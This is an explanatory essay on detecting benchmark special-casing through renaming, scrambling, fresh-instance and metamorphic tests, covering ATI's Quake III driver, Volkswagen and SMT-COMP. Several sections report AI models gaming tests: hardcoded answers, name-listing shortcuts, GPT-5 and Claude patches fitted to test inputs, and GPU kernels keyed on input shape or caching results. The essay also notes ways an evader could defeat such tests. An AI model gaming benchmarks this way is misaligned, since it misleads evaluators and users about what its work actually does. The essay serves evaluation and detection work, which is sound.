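# Renaming, scrambling and fresh-instance tests for programs that recognize their benchmark

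## What benchmark-specific branching is, and what each test changes

A benchmark is a published set of problems with known answers that people use to compare programs for solving such problems. The program may be a logic solver, a compiler, a graphics driver, or an AI agent together with its harness (the code, prompts and tools around the model). Its developers offer the score as evidence about a whole class of problems, most of which are not in any benchmark. Special-casing, also known as benchmark-specific branching, undermines that evidence because some of the program's behaviour depends on recognizing a known benchmark input rather than on solving the problem. Renaming, scrambling, fresh-instance and metamorphic tests check for special-casing by running the program on changed inputs.

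These tests are needed because a program can score well on known inputs either by solving them or by recognizing them. Weber, in *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks*, describes the extreme case for solvers that decide whether a logical formula has a solution. Someone could write a "solver" that looks up its input in the public problem library and reports the recorded answer. It would beat every genuine solver on the library but solve nothing new. Adding more published problems wouldn't help, because the program could look up those answers too. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of benchmarks for coding agents, makes the general point that a program that passes a fixed set of tests is guaranteed to match the task only on the behaviour those tests check.

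### Key, table and fallback

A simple model covers most of the cases. Given an input x, the program computes a key k(x), some feature of the input such as its file name or a hash of its text. The program also holds a table T. Then:

- if k(x) is in T, the program returns T[k(x)];
- otherwise it runs a fallback, g(x).

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reproduces a very small program of this kind, written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The task was to write a short Python function that takes a list and a string. The model's function checks whether the list matches either of two particular lists and, if so, returns the tuple stored for that list. The key is the list, the table has two entries, and there is no fallback, so any other list returns `None`. The function passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

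A table entry can be a setting, or a faster routine that is safe only on the recognized input, rather than an answer. Volkswagen's diesel software is an example. An emission controller controls how much urea solution is injected into the exhaust to reduce nitrogen oxides, and according to *Facets of Software Doping* (2018), Volkswagen's worked as expected only in or very near laboratory test conditions. Those conditions were the key, and the car ran the fallback on the road. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) traces the scandal to the regulator's reliance on a single, precisely defined test setup, which made the test trivial to recognize.

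Suppose now that a tester changes an original x into a variant x′ with the same correct answer. The change exposes the branch only if two things are true:

- (a) the change alters the key, so that k(x′) is no longer in the table;
- (b) the fallback does measurably worse than the table did.

If (a) fails, the program returns the stored answer, which is still right. If (b) fails, the program can no longer use its table, but this doesn't show in the score. Let s be the share of the originals that the table covers, and q the share of those that the fallback would also get right. When a test alters every key without affecting the fallback, the score drops by s × (1 − q). A program with stored answers for 30% of a benchmark and no working fallback loses 30 points. With a fallback that solves 80% of the same problems, it loses 6.

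A developer can therefore evade the tests by defeating (a) or (b). To defeat (a), the developer picks a key that the tester's changes don't affect, for instance by converting the input to a standard form before computing the key. To defeat (b), the developer improves the fallback until the table adds little, or keeps special cases only where the gain is too small to notice.

### What the four tests change

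Renaming changes only labels, such as file names, variable names or the names of objects in a puzzle. The structure, the order of the parts and the answer stay the same.

Permuting or re-encoding changes the form of the instance but keeps the answer. A tester might shuffle the assumptions, or write a < b as b > a. Scrambling usually means random renaming, reordering and re-encoding applied together. Keeping the answer the same is easy in a formal language and hard in English. In *LGMT*, a method for testing the logical reasoning of language models, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the answer changes. From "My car has four wheels" it follows that the speaker owns a car. If a tester replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, that conclusion no longer follows, so a model that changes its verdict is right but the test marks it wrong. To reduce this risk, they change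 a formal version of the problem using rules that preserve its logic, then translate it back into English.

A fresh instance is a new, unpublished problem that shares only its generating process with the benchmark. The program cannot have a stored answer for it, although a key based on some feature the process produces could still match. The drawback is that the tester has to find the correct answer to a problem nobody has solved before.

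Metamorphic testing avoids that price. The tester changes the input in a way that fixes how the new output must relate to the old one, and checks the relation without knowing either correct answer. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, introduced the technique to find ordinary bugs, in cases where nobody can practically verify a single output. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, a metamorphic relation is an implication between an input relation and an output relation:

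R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

The program f fails when its inputs satisfy the input relation but its outputs violate the output relation. Renaming and scrambling are metamorphic relations whose output relation is equality. The twenty rules in *LGMT* include renaming symbols and reordering premises.

Relations that predict a *different* output are harder for a lookup table to satisfy. Conditions (a) and (b) were based on the assumption that the correct answer stays the same. If the answer changes but the key doesn't, the program returns the old entry and fails, however good its fallback is. A developer can avoid this only with a key that changes whenever the answer does. The changed key sends the input to the fallback, so the result then depends on (b).

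### A shortest-path solver that cheats

Suppose a program is said to find the shortest route between two points on any map. One benchmark file lists four roads (A–B of length 4, B–C of length 3, A–C of length 8 and C–D of length 2), and the task is to find the shortest route from A to D. The program's table contains the correct answer, A–B–C–D, with length 9. Its fallback picks the route with the fewest roads, which is often the shortest but here is A–C–D, with length 10.

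Three versions of the program differ only in the key, which is the file's name, a hash of the file's contents, or the sorted list of road lengths (here 2, 3, 4, 8). Each row of the table below describes one change to the benchmark file. Everything else stays the same, including the file's name unless noted otherwise.

| Change | Key: file name | Key: hash of contents | Key: sorted road lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
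| Rename the file | caught | missed | missed |
| Rename the points A–D | missed | caught | missed |
| Shuffle the order of the roads | missed | caught | missed |
| Add a point partway along B–C | missed | caught | caught |
| Fresh maps, new file names | caught | caught | caught |
| Metamorphic: swap start and end | missed | caught | missed |
| Metamorphic: split the route at C | caught | caught | caught |

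The hash looks like the most careful key and is the easiest to break, because altering a single character sends the program to its fallback. The sorted road lengths are much tougher. No renaming or reordering touches them, so a tester who scrambles the file thoroughly in those two ways, sees no drop and clears the program has cleared a cheat. Adding a point partway along B–C, so that one road of length 3 becomes two of lengths 1 and 2, does change the list while leaving the answer at 9. The fallback then returns 10. (A key that first merged such pairs of roads back into one would survive this as well.)

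Both metamorphic rows come from Chen and colleagues, who use shortest paths as one of their examples. On a map of two-way roads, the distance from D to A must equal the distance from A to D. The file-name and road-length versions satisfy this without computing anything, since they return 9 both times. Splitting the route is a stricter test. C lies on the route the program returned, so the distances from A to C and from C to D must add up to 9. The file-name and road-length versions fail because their keys still match and they return 9 for each half, a total of 18. The hash version uses its fallback, which returns 8 and 2, so its total is 10 and it fails by one.

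If the tester had split the route at B, the test would have missed the hash version, because the fallback happens to give the right answers for both halves, 4 and 5. Condition (b) would have failed by luck, which is why testing one variant establishes little. The fresh-instance test has the same weakness. Its row is marked "caught" on the assumption that the tester tries enough new maps for the fallback's errors to show.

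### Three causes of a drop

So far, every drop in score has come from an explicit branch, which is code that checks for known inputs, but two other things also lower the score on changed inputs.

A language model whose training data included the benchmark may reproduce from memory answers that it could not have worked out. Zhou and colleagues give this risk as a reason to distrust fixed reasoning benchmarks in general. In terms of the model above, the weights serve as both table and key, but the key can match approximately. An explicit branch stops matching as soon as its key changes, whereas a memorized answer may well survive light rewording and become less likely only as the variant moves further from the published text.

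The other is sensitivity to form. A program with no special cases or stored answers can still do worse when the same problem is written differently. Weber warns that logic solvers rely on complex heuristics, and that merely renaming variables can have a "tremendous impact" on the time they take. Zhou and colleagues ran six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 3,091 pairs of logically equivalent problems and found them particularly sensitive to renamed symbols and rephrased conclusions. Inconsistent answers to a pair show a real defect in the model's reasoning, but they are weak evidence of special-casing, because a model that had never seen the benchmark could fail in the same way.

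Comparing tests helps to pull these causes apart. An honest but form-sensitive solver should lose points under renaming and hold its score on fresh instances written in the benchmark's usual style, provided that the new problems are no harder. A program living on stored answers, whether in code or in weights, loses points on the fresh instances as well. Another safeguard is a control solver, one known to contain no special cases, run on the same originals and variants to show how large an innocent drop is. (How large a drop has to be before it counts as evidence is a statistical question for later.)

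A tester can sometimes remove honest sensitivity from the experiment. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A checker that only compares labels on the given trains accepts that list. Helff and colleagues checked each answer twice, first on the original trains, then with every train and car renamed but colours and other attributes unchanged. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check but failed the second. The model answers once and never sees the new names, so they can't confuse it, and a real rule holds under any names. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano, a small model, produced 368 shortcuts, while the full GPT-5 produced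 4 and GPT-4o produced none.

In the same work, Helff and colleagues showed where such answers can come from by training two copies of one 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding one through the ordinary checker and the other through the renaming check. With the ordinary checker, the gap between the reward the model earned and what its answers would have earned under renaming grew to about 3.5 points out of 10 after 500 training steps. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one model and one family of puzzles, but it shows that training with a fixed checker can lead a model to special-case even when its trainers never asked for it.

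### Why run tests when the code is open

If a program's source is available, reading it is sometimes the most direct way to find a benchmark-specific branch. Weber notes that most solvers in the competition he studied are open source and counts this as a protection against cheating. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) defines "clean" and "doped" programs formally, so that existing verification tools can check a program against the definition. Both approaches get harder as programs grow. An optimized library or a compiler can contain thousands of legitimate branches for particular input shapes and sizes, and a benchmark-specific branch looks much like the rest. One C compiler, discussed below, turned out to be a table of stored answers.

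Special cases can also be hard to recognize. A reader can't tell from a table of hashes what the inputs are or why someone chose them. In the train puzzles, GPT-5 once wrote its list of individual car names as a rule that a train is eastbound if it has any of the named cars. This looks like a general rule, but it fails when the cars are renamed.

The purpose of a branch can be unclear even when the branch is easy to see in the code. Yao and colleagues describe a coding task about moving readers' notes from one library record to another, where the program has to report how many notes it failed to move because of a conflict. The submitted code always returned 1, and it passed because the official test contained exactly one conflict. Yao and colleagues decline to call the constant proof of deliberate gaming, since the task description's own example spoke of "one failure". They became convinced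 that the code departed from the task by running it on other inputs. In one case, one note had a conflict and another could have moved freely, but the code moved neither. Their auditing procedure makes such tests a general requirement, and gives little weight to a suspicion from reading code until someone has a test that the suspect program fails and a correct one passes.

A language model may have no readable code to inspect for benchmark-specific branches. Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, and published weights are billions of numbers with no explicit line such as "if the input is problem 12". Helff and colleagues designed their renaming check for this situation, and it needs only the model's final answer. The check can establish that an answer depends on the names in the problem, but not whether the model worked out the trick in its reasoning or used it out of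 habit learned in training.

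## Code that is fast only on the benchmark, from Quake III in 2001 to AI-optimized libraries in 2025

Reviewers of graphics cards couldn't read the code either, because in 2001 the big manufacturers shipped their drivers, the software that turns a game's drawing commands into instructions for the card, without source code. Reviewers ranked cards by frame rate, the number of images a card draws per second, and relied most on the game *Quake III Arena* to measure it. The review site HardOCP called the game "the de facto 3D benchmark in the world at this time", in an article that Smith quoted on Linux.com.

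When a benchmark measures speed, a special case only has to make the program faster on that benchmark. The output may stay correct, and a tester who compares only outputs would then miss the special case.

### Renaming Quake to Quack

In October 2001 HardOCP suspected that ATI had tailored the driver for its new card, the Radeon 8500, to Quake III. Slashdot's *ATI Drivers Geared For Quake 3?* (2001), posted on 24 October, describes how HardOCP checked. A program called "quackifier" replaced every "Quake" in the game's executable with "Quack" and saved the result as a new executable, Quack3. HardOCP ran both versions on the same computer with the same operating system and driver, and Quack3 ran about 15% slower. Slashdot reports this figure second-hand, without a screen resolution or detail settings, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

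Quack3 also looked better than Quake III. A texture is the picture that a game pastes onto a surface, and MIP maps are smaller copies of it for surfaces further from the viewer. According to Tom's Hardware's *RADEON 8500*, the driver detected Quake III and changed how it handled the MIP maps, which raised the frame rate and visibly degraded the image. Slashdot commenters, summarizing a German test, instead described textures stored with fewer colours and drawn as if they were further away. The Register guessed at heavier compression in *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks*. In all of these accounts, the card drew faster because it had less texture data to move.

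The test is convincing because it changed so little. "Quake" and "Quack" have the same number of letters, so the swap doesn't shift the rest of the file, and the game still sent the card the same drawing commands. As one Slashdot commenter pointed out, Quack3 would have benefited just as much if ATI had tuned its driver to the way Quake III draws. A game's name has no bearing on how to draw a scene, so even a small change in speed would have needed explaining.

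Another commenter wondered whether the edit had broken something in the game, and wanted to see Quack3 run on a card from NVIDIA, ATI's main rival. A game that can't find its settings under the new name, for example, might start with different ones. The NVIDIA card would have served as a control solver. If Quack3 had slowed down there too, the fault would have been in the game. The difference in image quality went away with ATI's next driver, which made a fault in the game unlikely. HardOCP changed the file's name and the text inside the file together, so its test couldn't show which of them the driver used as its key.

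### ATI's defence and Carmack's rule

ATI said the textures were blurred because of a fault that kept the driver from correctly interpreting the texture-quality slider in Quake III. *ATI's Radeon 8500 November Driver Update* (Altavilla, 2001) reports that the company spoke of "conflicts in texture resolutions" in a conference call. A bug could explain the blurring, but it could explain why the textures became sharp when the game's name changed only if it was in code that the driver ran just for Quake III. HardOCP had alleged that such code existed.

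The Register defended the special case itself, arguing that ATI's engineers had given up a little texture quality for a higher frame rate, as most players already did with the game's own settings. It could see the difference clearly only after enlarging the picture to 400%. Every buyer also received the same driver, so players got the frame rate that reviewers had measured.

ATI's driver was tested on Quake III, a game that customers played every day, whereas Volkswagen's software worked as expected in the laboratory and differently on the road. But reviewers also used the frame rate to compare ATI's card with NVIDIA's, and that comparison was misleading because the two cards were no longer drawing the same picture. In *Radeon 8500 vs. Ti500*, Weinand found that the Radeon was slightly faster than NVIDIA's GeForce3 Ti 500 in Quake III, but at lower image quality. When he later tested a corrected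 driver, he greyed out the old scores as not directly comparable.

John Carmack, who programmed Quake III at id Software, gave his view on 16 November 2001 in his public work log, which Slashdot's *Carmack On ATI's Driver Modifications* reproduces. He began with the optimizations that help in all cases and cost nothing, which nobody disputes. The difficult decisions are about trades, and he distinguished several:

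- A driver can make common operations faster and let rare ones go slowly.
- It can lower image quality a little, partly within the room that the graphics standard allows.
- It can break the standard. A driver might, for instance, save a few processor cycles by not storing a colour value, and then be unable to answer a program that asks for it.

Carmack said of the ATI case, "Making any automatic optimization based on a benchmark name is wrong." Reviewers run a benchmark to learn how a whole class of similar programs will perform, and they can't learn that from a gain confined to the benchmark. He also ruled out any automatic departure from the standard, even one that does no harm today, because the next version of a game may depend on the behaviour the driver skipped.

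He was more relaxed about letting users trade image quality for speed. He thought a driver could offer lower texture quality as an option, provided that its default settings fully conformed to the standard, and could use a game's name to remember the user's choice for that game. He also accepted that drivers sometimes have to identify a program to work around its bugs. On this view, ATI's fault was to reduce texture quality automatically, in a game widely used as a benchmark, instead of offering the reduction as a setting in the driver's control panel. ATI told Altavilla that the improvements in its November driver included more user control over the balance between image quality and speed.

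Carmack's reason also applies to drivers that recognize a game by something other than its name. A driver could recognize Quake III by its characteristic sequence of drawing commands and speed up only that game. Its Quake III results would be just as uninformative about other games, but it would pass the Quack test.

### What the corrected driver showed about the card

On 14 November 2001, three weeks after the Slashdot story, the review site AnandTech tested the Radeon 8500 with ATI's new driver and found the image quality identical to the GeForce3's. At 1024 × 768 with 32-bit colour, on the game's High Quality setting, the Radeon drew 209 frames per second and the GeForce3 Ti 500 drew 217, a gap of under 4%. Weinand's *RADEON 8500* also found the two cards practically level after ATI had removed the special case.

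The Radeon was fast enough to keep up without a trick, at least in Quake III. The 15% drop in the Quack test measured what ATI's October driver did when it failed to recognize the game, and was a poor measure of what the card could do with better software. AnandTech had already noted in October that the Radeon had more memory bandwidth than the Ti 500 on paper, 8.8 against 8.0 gigabytes per second, and had named drivers as ATI's biggest problem. In that October test the Radeon trailed by about 7% in Quake III, though on a different computer, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable.

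ATI told AnandTech that its optimizations now worked in every game built on the Quake III engine, the underlying software that other studios licensed. Results from a test version of one such game, *Return to Castle Wolfenstein*, fit that claim: the Radeon was 3% behind at 1024 × 768 and nearly 7% ahead at 1600 × 1200. A driver that recognized more games by name could have produced the same result, so renaming Wolfenstein would still have been a useful test. In *Unreal Tournament*, which uses a different engine, the Radeon managed 85 frames per second against 124.

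ATI had a real improvement for one engine, and whether to call it general depends on what the benchmark is supposed to represent. The Quake III score was good evidence for someone choosing a card for Quake-engine games, but it was badly misleading for someone who played Unreal Tournament, even without the name check.

Reviewers kept using the renaming test. In one case quoted in *Intel IGPs Use Murky Optimisations for 3DMark Vantage*, they ran the game *Crysis Warhead* under its own name and again as "Crisis.exe", because Intel's driver listed the game among the programs to detect. The same driver raised Intel's score on the 3DMark Vantage benchmark from 2132 to 2931. A rival AMD chipset scored 2161 but ran *Crysis* at twice Intel's frame rate.

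### Two shortcuts by AI models in GSO

AI models now write performance code, and some of it is also fast only on the benchmark. In the GSO (General Software Optimization) benchmark, a model has to make some operation in a real software library faster. A patch succeeds if the library still passes its correctness tests and reaches at least 95% of the speed-up that a human expert achieved.

In 2025 GSO's maintainers added a second check. They gave GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short list of criteria, asked it several times whether the model's patch was a real improvement, and took the majority verdict. By this measure, the model tried to game the benchmark in about 30% of the attempts they examined, and in 18% it did so and still passed the correctness tests. The speed threshold filtered out most of these, leaving 1–5%. The verdicts come from a language model,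 though the maintainers tuned it by checking hundreds of cases by hand. The verdicts also cover every kind of gaming, including tampering with the test environment. Two of the published cases involve code that is good only for the inputs the tests use.

One concerns `exp`, the exponential function in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. The human expert had added faster routines for half-precision numbers inside NumPy's built-in operation, which sped it up however a program called it. GPT-5 used a lookup table instead. A half-precision number takes up 16 bits, so only 65,536 are possible, and GPT-5's code computes the exponential of each one once and stores the results. The patch puts this code in front of the original function and uses the table when the input is in half precision and the call has the default options. The original function handles all other calls.

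GPT-5's version returns the right number for every input, because the table is complete and the fallback is NumPy's own code. Outside half precision it is only slow. It is in fact slightly slower than before, since every call now passes through an extra check written in Python. (It also takes away some standard features of NumPy's built-in functions, so a program that relies on those could fail.)

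The other case comes from Hugging Face's Datasets library, which lets a program select rows of a table by listing their numbers. If the numbers are consecutive, the library can take the whole block in one step, about 100 times faster than collecting the rows one by one. The difficulty is checking quickly whether they are consecutive. The expert's code compared the entire list with a counter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's code checked only the first, middle and last entries, and took the fast route if those three matched the values they would have in a consecutive list.

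This one returns wrong answers. Given the row numbers 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, the check finds 0 at the start, 2 in the middle and 4 at the end, so the library returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, with row 3 in place of row 7. GSO's tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, none of which exposed the error. More random lists wouldn't have helped much, because if each row number is an independent random draw from 1,000 rows, the chance that the middle and last entries both match a consecutive list is at most one in a million.

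A metamorphic test finds the error. Swapping two entries in the list of row numbers should swap the same two rows in the result. But if the list runs from 0 to 6 and the test swaps the 1 and the 2, the three sampled entries are still 0, 3 and 6, so the library takes the fast route and returns the rows in their original order.

Both patches closely resemble special-casing, because the condition for taking the fast route fits the test inputs much better than it fits the problem. But neither recognizes a particular benchmark file the way ATI's driver did. GPT-5's table is useful to anyone who works with half-precision numbers, and a hurried human programmer could have written the three-point check.

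### Why timing has to be repeated on changed inputs

Comparing outputs on new inputs will never reveal a problem with the `exp` patch, because its fallback is the original library function, which gets every answer right. The patch loses speed on the changed inputs, so only a test that measures speed on them can find the problem.

Raw running times aren't enough for this. A 64-bit number takes up four times as much memory as a 16-bit one, so honest code also slows down when the data type changes. The tester has to time the old code as well, and compare speed-ups:

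S(x) = (time of the old code on x) / (time of the new code on x)

If S is 10 on an original and still about 10 on a variant, the improvement carries over. If S falls to 1, the new code is no faster than the old code outside the benchmark. Timing the old code shows how much of the slowdown comes from the changed input itself, as testing the NVIDIA card would have done in the Quack test.

The benefit to a user depends on how often their inputs take the fast route. If that route is 10 times faster and applies to a fraction p of the program's old running time, the whole program speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − p + p/10). That factor is 10 on a benchmark made up entirely of matching inputs (p = 1), but only about 1.05 for a user with p = 0.05.

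A tester also has to choose what to change. Renaming exposed ATI's driver but would not expose the `exp` patch, which takes a different data type or an unusual call to reveal. The row-selection patch ignores the data type and fails on particular values. Other code depends on the input's shape, which is the number of rows, columns and further dimensions in an array. Because the tester doesn't know in advance which property the code depends on, the timing runs should vary the name, data type, shape and values separately. A drop in S then also identifies that property.

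### Speed-ups claimed for AI-written GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs an operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make AI systems cheaper to run, and several groups now use language models to write them. The usual benchmark, KernelBench, consists of 250 operations written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The model writes kernels for these operations, and the benchmark measures how much faster they run than the PyTorch versions.

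KernelBench's original tests were easy to game. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) reports kernels that passed them with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. It also notes that KernelBench tested each operation on only one input configuration, which can't show whether a kernel works on others. The replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, runs each kernel on several configurations.

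*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel by GPT-5.5 that recognizes the benchmark by the shape of the input. The task was ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench draws its test numbers at random between 0 and 1, so none is negative and the correct output is identical to the input. GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed with a measured speed-up of 374 times.

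To catch such kernels, Zhang and colleagues ran every kernel on the standard inputs and on copies with all values multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1. They counted a kernel that failed on any of these as wrong and left its speed out of the average. They also changed the PyTorch baseline, because KernelBench had left off TF32, a mode that multiplies matrices much faster on recent NVIDIA hardware at slightly reduced precision. TF32 takes one line of code to switch on, so any kernel that used it had an easy speed advantage.

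GPT-5.5 had the best result of the seven models they tested, and its average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88 when they made both changes. A value below 1 means that its kernels were slower than PyTorch. It would be a mistake to read the whole fall as the price of special-casing, because most of it comes from the fairer comparison with TF32. On the 100 simplest operations, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the altered inputs by themselves:

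| GPT-5.5, single operations | Average speed-up over PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Original KernelBench rules | 1.37 |
| Altered inputs added | 1.17 |
| Altered inputs and TF32 | 0.90 |

The altered inputs made much less difference on the 97 usable tasks that chain several operations together. TF32 lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the altered inputs lowered it further to 0.85.

Even the fall from 1.37 to 1.17 doesn't mean that shortcuts were common. Zhang and colleagues use a geometric mean, which one kernel in 100 with a 374-fold speed-up raises by about 6% compared with a kernel that only matches PyTorch. Three such kernels could account for the fall. GPT-5.5 could also write kernels without shortcuts for nearly all of these tasks. Under the stricter rules, at least one of its five attempts was still correct for 99 of the 100 operations. As with the Radeon, the shortcut didn't mean that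 its author couldn't do the job without one. But the versions without shortcuts were slower than PyTorch on average, so the claim of a speed-up didn't hold.

Zhang and colleagues used the altered inputs only to check correctness. They timed every kernel on the standard inputs, to keep the numbers comparable with earlier ones, so they would miss a shortcut that is correct on all inputs but fast only on the standard ones. Suppose a ReLU kernel first scanned the input for negative numbers and returned it unchanged if there were none. It would give the right output on all four sets of inputs, but they would time it only on inputs without negative numbers, where the shortcut saves time.

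They also deliberately left the shapes alone. Programmers often write a kernel for one fixed shape because it allows optimizations that a general kernel can't use, and Zhang and colleagues regard the practice as legitimate. That is reasonable if the kernel is for a single AI model that always uses the same shapes. But if someone offers it as a faster replacement for PyTorch's ReLU, users will call it with many different shapes, so timing it on other shapes is a fair test.

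One way to include such timings in the score is to report the worst case. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) runs its kernels on all of robust-kbench's configurations and reports the minimum speed-up. A kernel that is 50 times faster on one configuration and no faster on the other nine has an average speed-up of 5.9 and a minimum of 1. One slow configuration can give a low minimum to a kernel that does not special-case the benchmark, but nobody can raise the minimum by adding a fast route for a single case.

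Some kernels recognize a repeated input within the same test run. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions by AI agents, 14.5% of the total, for gaming the evaluation. In 67 of them, the kernel stored the correct result during the correctness check and returned it during the timing runs. Fresh inputs for each timed run defeat this only if the tester also checks the outputs of those runs, since a kernel that returns a stale result is still very fast. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, also defends against kernels that key on the identity of the input. Its defences include hidden test cases, with the option of refreshing the inputs and varying their addresses in memory. Changing the inputs doesn't help against the most common trick in *SOL-ExecBench*, used by 259 kernels, which was to compute at lower precision than the task required, because such a kernel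 runs just as fast on new inputs.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) replaces the artificial test by running each kernel in the software that companies use to run language models. It measures how long the whole system takes to produce its first word fragment and each one after that. It also checks the accuracy of the model's answers, which a kernel that returns stale results would soon reduce. A kernel could still be fast only on the workload chosen for the test, but it would be an improvement for a company that runs the same model on similar requests.

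## Logic solvers that could look up the answer, and how the SMT competition scrambles its problems

A driver or kernel that recognizes its input still has to draw the picture or fill the array, but a logic solver can skip the work completely. Its whole answer is one word, and a public problem file often contains that word. The organizers of the yearly SMT competition therefore scramble every problem before giving it to a solver. Weber, who helped to organize the 2015 competition, wrote a program to test whether the scrambling would stop a cheat and found that it didn't.

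### What an SMT solver decides

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT solver takes a list of statements about unknown numbers, functions and other objects, and tries to decide whether any choice of values makes them all true. It returns `sat` if such a choice exists, `unsat` if none does, and `unknown` if it can't decide. The "theories" are sets of rules, such as those of integer arithmetic, that the solver applies to the statements.

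Weber's example has an unknown integer x and an unknown function f, which takes two integers and returns one. It makes three statements:

- for every integer y, f(y, y) < y
- x > 0
- f(x, x) > 2x

Setting y = x in the statement about every integer shows that f(x, x) is smaller than x. But f(x, x) must also be larger than 2x, and no positive number is larger than its own double, so the answer is `unsat`.

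Real problems are much bigger, and some files run to several gigabytes. Most of the problems come from practical work, according to *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library* (Schurr, Bobot and colleagues, 2026). One of its examples comes from checking proposed rules for simplifying operations on binary numbers.

### Why the problems are public

The competition, SMT-COMP, has run since 2005 and takes its problems from a public library called SMT-LIB. The competition used 1,360 problems in its first year and 154,238 in 2015. The 2025 release of the library holds 495,180 problems.

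Anyone may contribute problems, including the developers of competing solvers, who could submit problems that suit their own program. The organizers reduce this advantage by publishing every eligible problem before the competition, so that rivals can prepare too. They encourage developers to study the problems and tune their solvers to them. In 2015 they also admitted only problems with a known answer, which let them check each solver's output.

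These arrangements are sensible, but they give anyone who wants to cheat both the questions and the answers. Under the rules, solvers therefore "must not rely on previously determined identifying syntactic characteristics of competition benchmarks" when they test satisfiability, and any violation counts as cheating.

A lookup table breaks this rule and ordinary tuning doesn't, but some solvers fall in between. Schurr and colleagues mention that solvers can use data about a problem, such as how often each symbol occurs, to choose a solving strategy. If the counts are typical of thousands of problems from a verification tool, and the solver picks the strategy that usually works best on those, it will probably do well on the tool's next problem too. If the counts match only one published problem, the same code is a special case for that problem. The rule sets no minimum number of problems that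 a characteristic must cover before it stops being "identifying".

### The scrambler used from 2011

The organizers already had a scrambler in 2006, and SMT-COMP replaced it the following year with a new one by Aaron Stump. From 2011 they used a program by Alberto Griggio, whose workings Weber was apparently the first to describe. It reads a problem and prints it again with these changes:

1. It drops comments, surplus spaces and brackets, and information lines that have no logical effect. In Weber's example, one of those lines gives the answer.
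2. It replaces the names with x1, x2, x3 and so on, in the order in which they appear in the file.
3. It shuffles variables that the same phrase introduces, as in "for every a and b".
4. It shuffles the arguments of operations whose order doesn't matter, such as addition.
5. It turns round about half of the comparisons, so that a < b becomes b > a.
6. It shuffles neighbouring declarations, the lines that introduce names.
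7. It shuffles neighbouring assertions, the lines that make statements.

Some branches of SMT allow only certain forms of expression, so the scrambler does not change arguments or comparisons when doing so would make the file invalid.

A number called the seed fixes all the random choices, so the same seed always produces the same scrambled file. In Weber's example, f becomes x1, x becomes x2 and y becomes x3:

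| Original | Scrambled |
|---|---|
| Answer: `unsat` | (removed) |
| f is a function of two integers | x2 is an integer |
| x is an integer | x1 is a function of two integers |
| for every y, f(y, y) < y | x2 · 2 < x1(x2, x2) |
| x > 0 | x2 > 0 |
| f(x, x) > 2 · x | for every x3, x3 > x1(x3, x3) |

The scrambler has swapped the declarations, reversed the order of the assertions, flipped two of the three comparisons and swapped the factors in the multiplication. It could have printed this problem in 192 ways (2 orders for the declarations, 6 for the assertions, 8 combinations of comparisons and 2 orders for the factors). A program that looked up answers by a hash of the original file would not recognize any of them.

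### Weber's lookup program

The scrambler's weakness was that it numbered the new names in the order of the original file. That file is public, so anyone could work out in advance which new name each old one would get. Only the order of the parts remained random, and a program could use the predictable names to put the parts back in order. It could therefore reduce the original and all its scrambled versions to one standard form without knowing the seed.

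Weber built a demonstration program that did this and then looked up the recorded answer. He ran it on all 154,238 problems from the main track of the 2015 competition, scrambled with the organizers' seed. He used the same type of machine as the competition and the same limit of 2,400 seconds per problem. The program answered every problem correctly. It took 7,729 seconds in total, an average of 0.05 seconds per problem, and no problem took longer than 37 seconds.

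For comparison, he took the fastest time any real entrant had achieved on each problem. These times added up to 1,721,874 seconds, about 223 times as long as the lookup program took. On 482 problems every entrant had run out of time, and these timeouts, at 2,400 seconds each, make up about two-thirds of the total. Without them, the total is still more than 70 times the lookup program's time for the entire set.

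Real solvers were faster than the lookup program on some problems, mostly very easy ones. The program has to read and standardize the whole file before it can answer. Its running time therefore depends on the problem's size and hardly at all on its difficulty, whereas a real solver can get stuck on a short file if the problem is hard.

In the key-and-fallback model, the scrambler changed each problem's text but not the program's key. A program can use the same approach against any scrambler if it can quickly compute one standard form for all the variants of a problem. Applying more shuffles of the same kind, or scrambling twice, doesn't help, because the standard form stays the same.

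The sorted list of road lengths in the shortest-path example was a cruder key of this type, because two different maps can have the same list. In Weber's standard form, two problems match only if each is a scrambled version of the other, so they must have the same answer. SMT-COMP ranks a solver with fewer wrong answers above one with more, however many problems each solves (Bobot, Déharbe and colleagues, 2025, *20th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2025)*). A solver that looked up answers could therefore lose its division if its key occasionally confused two problems.

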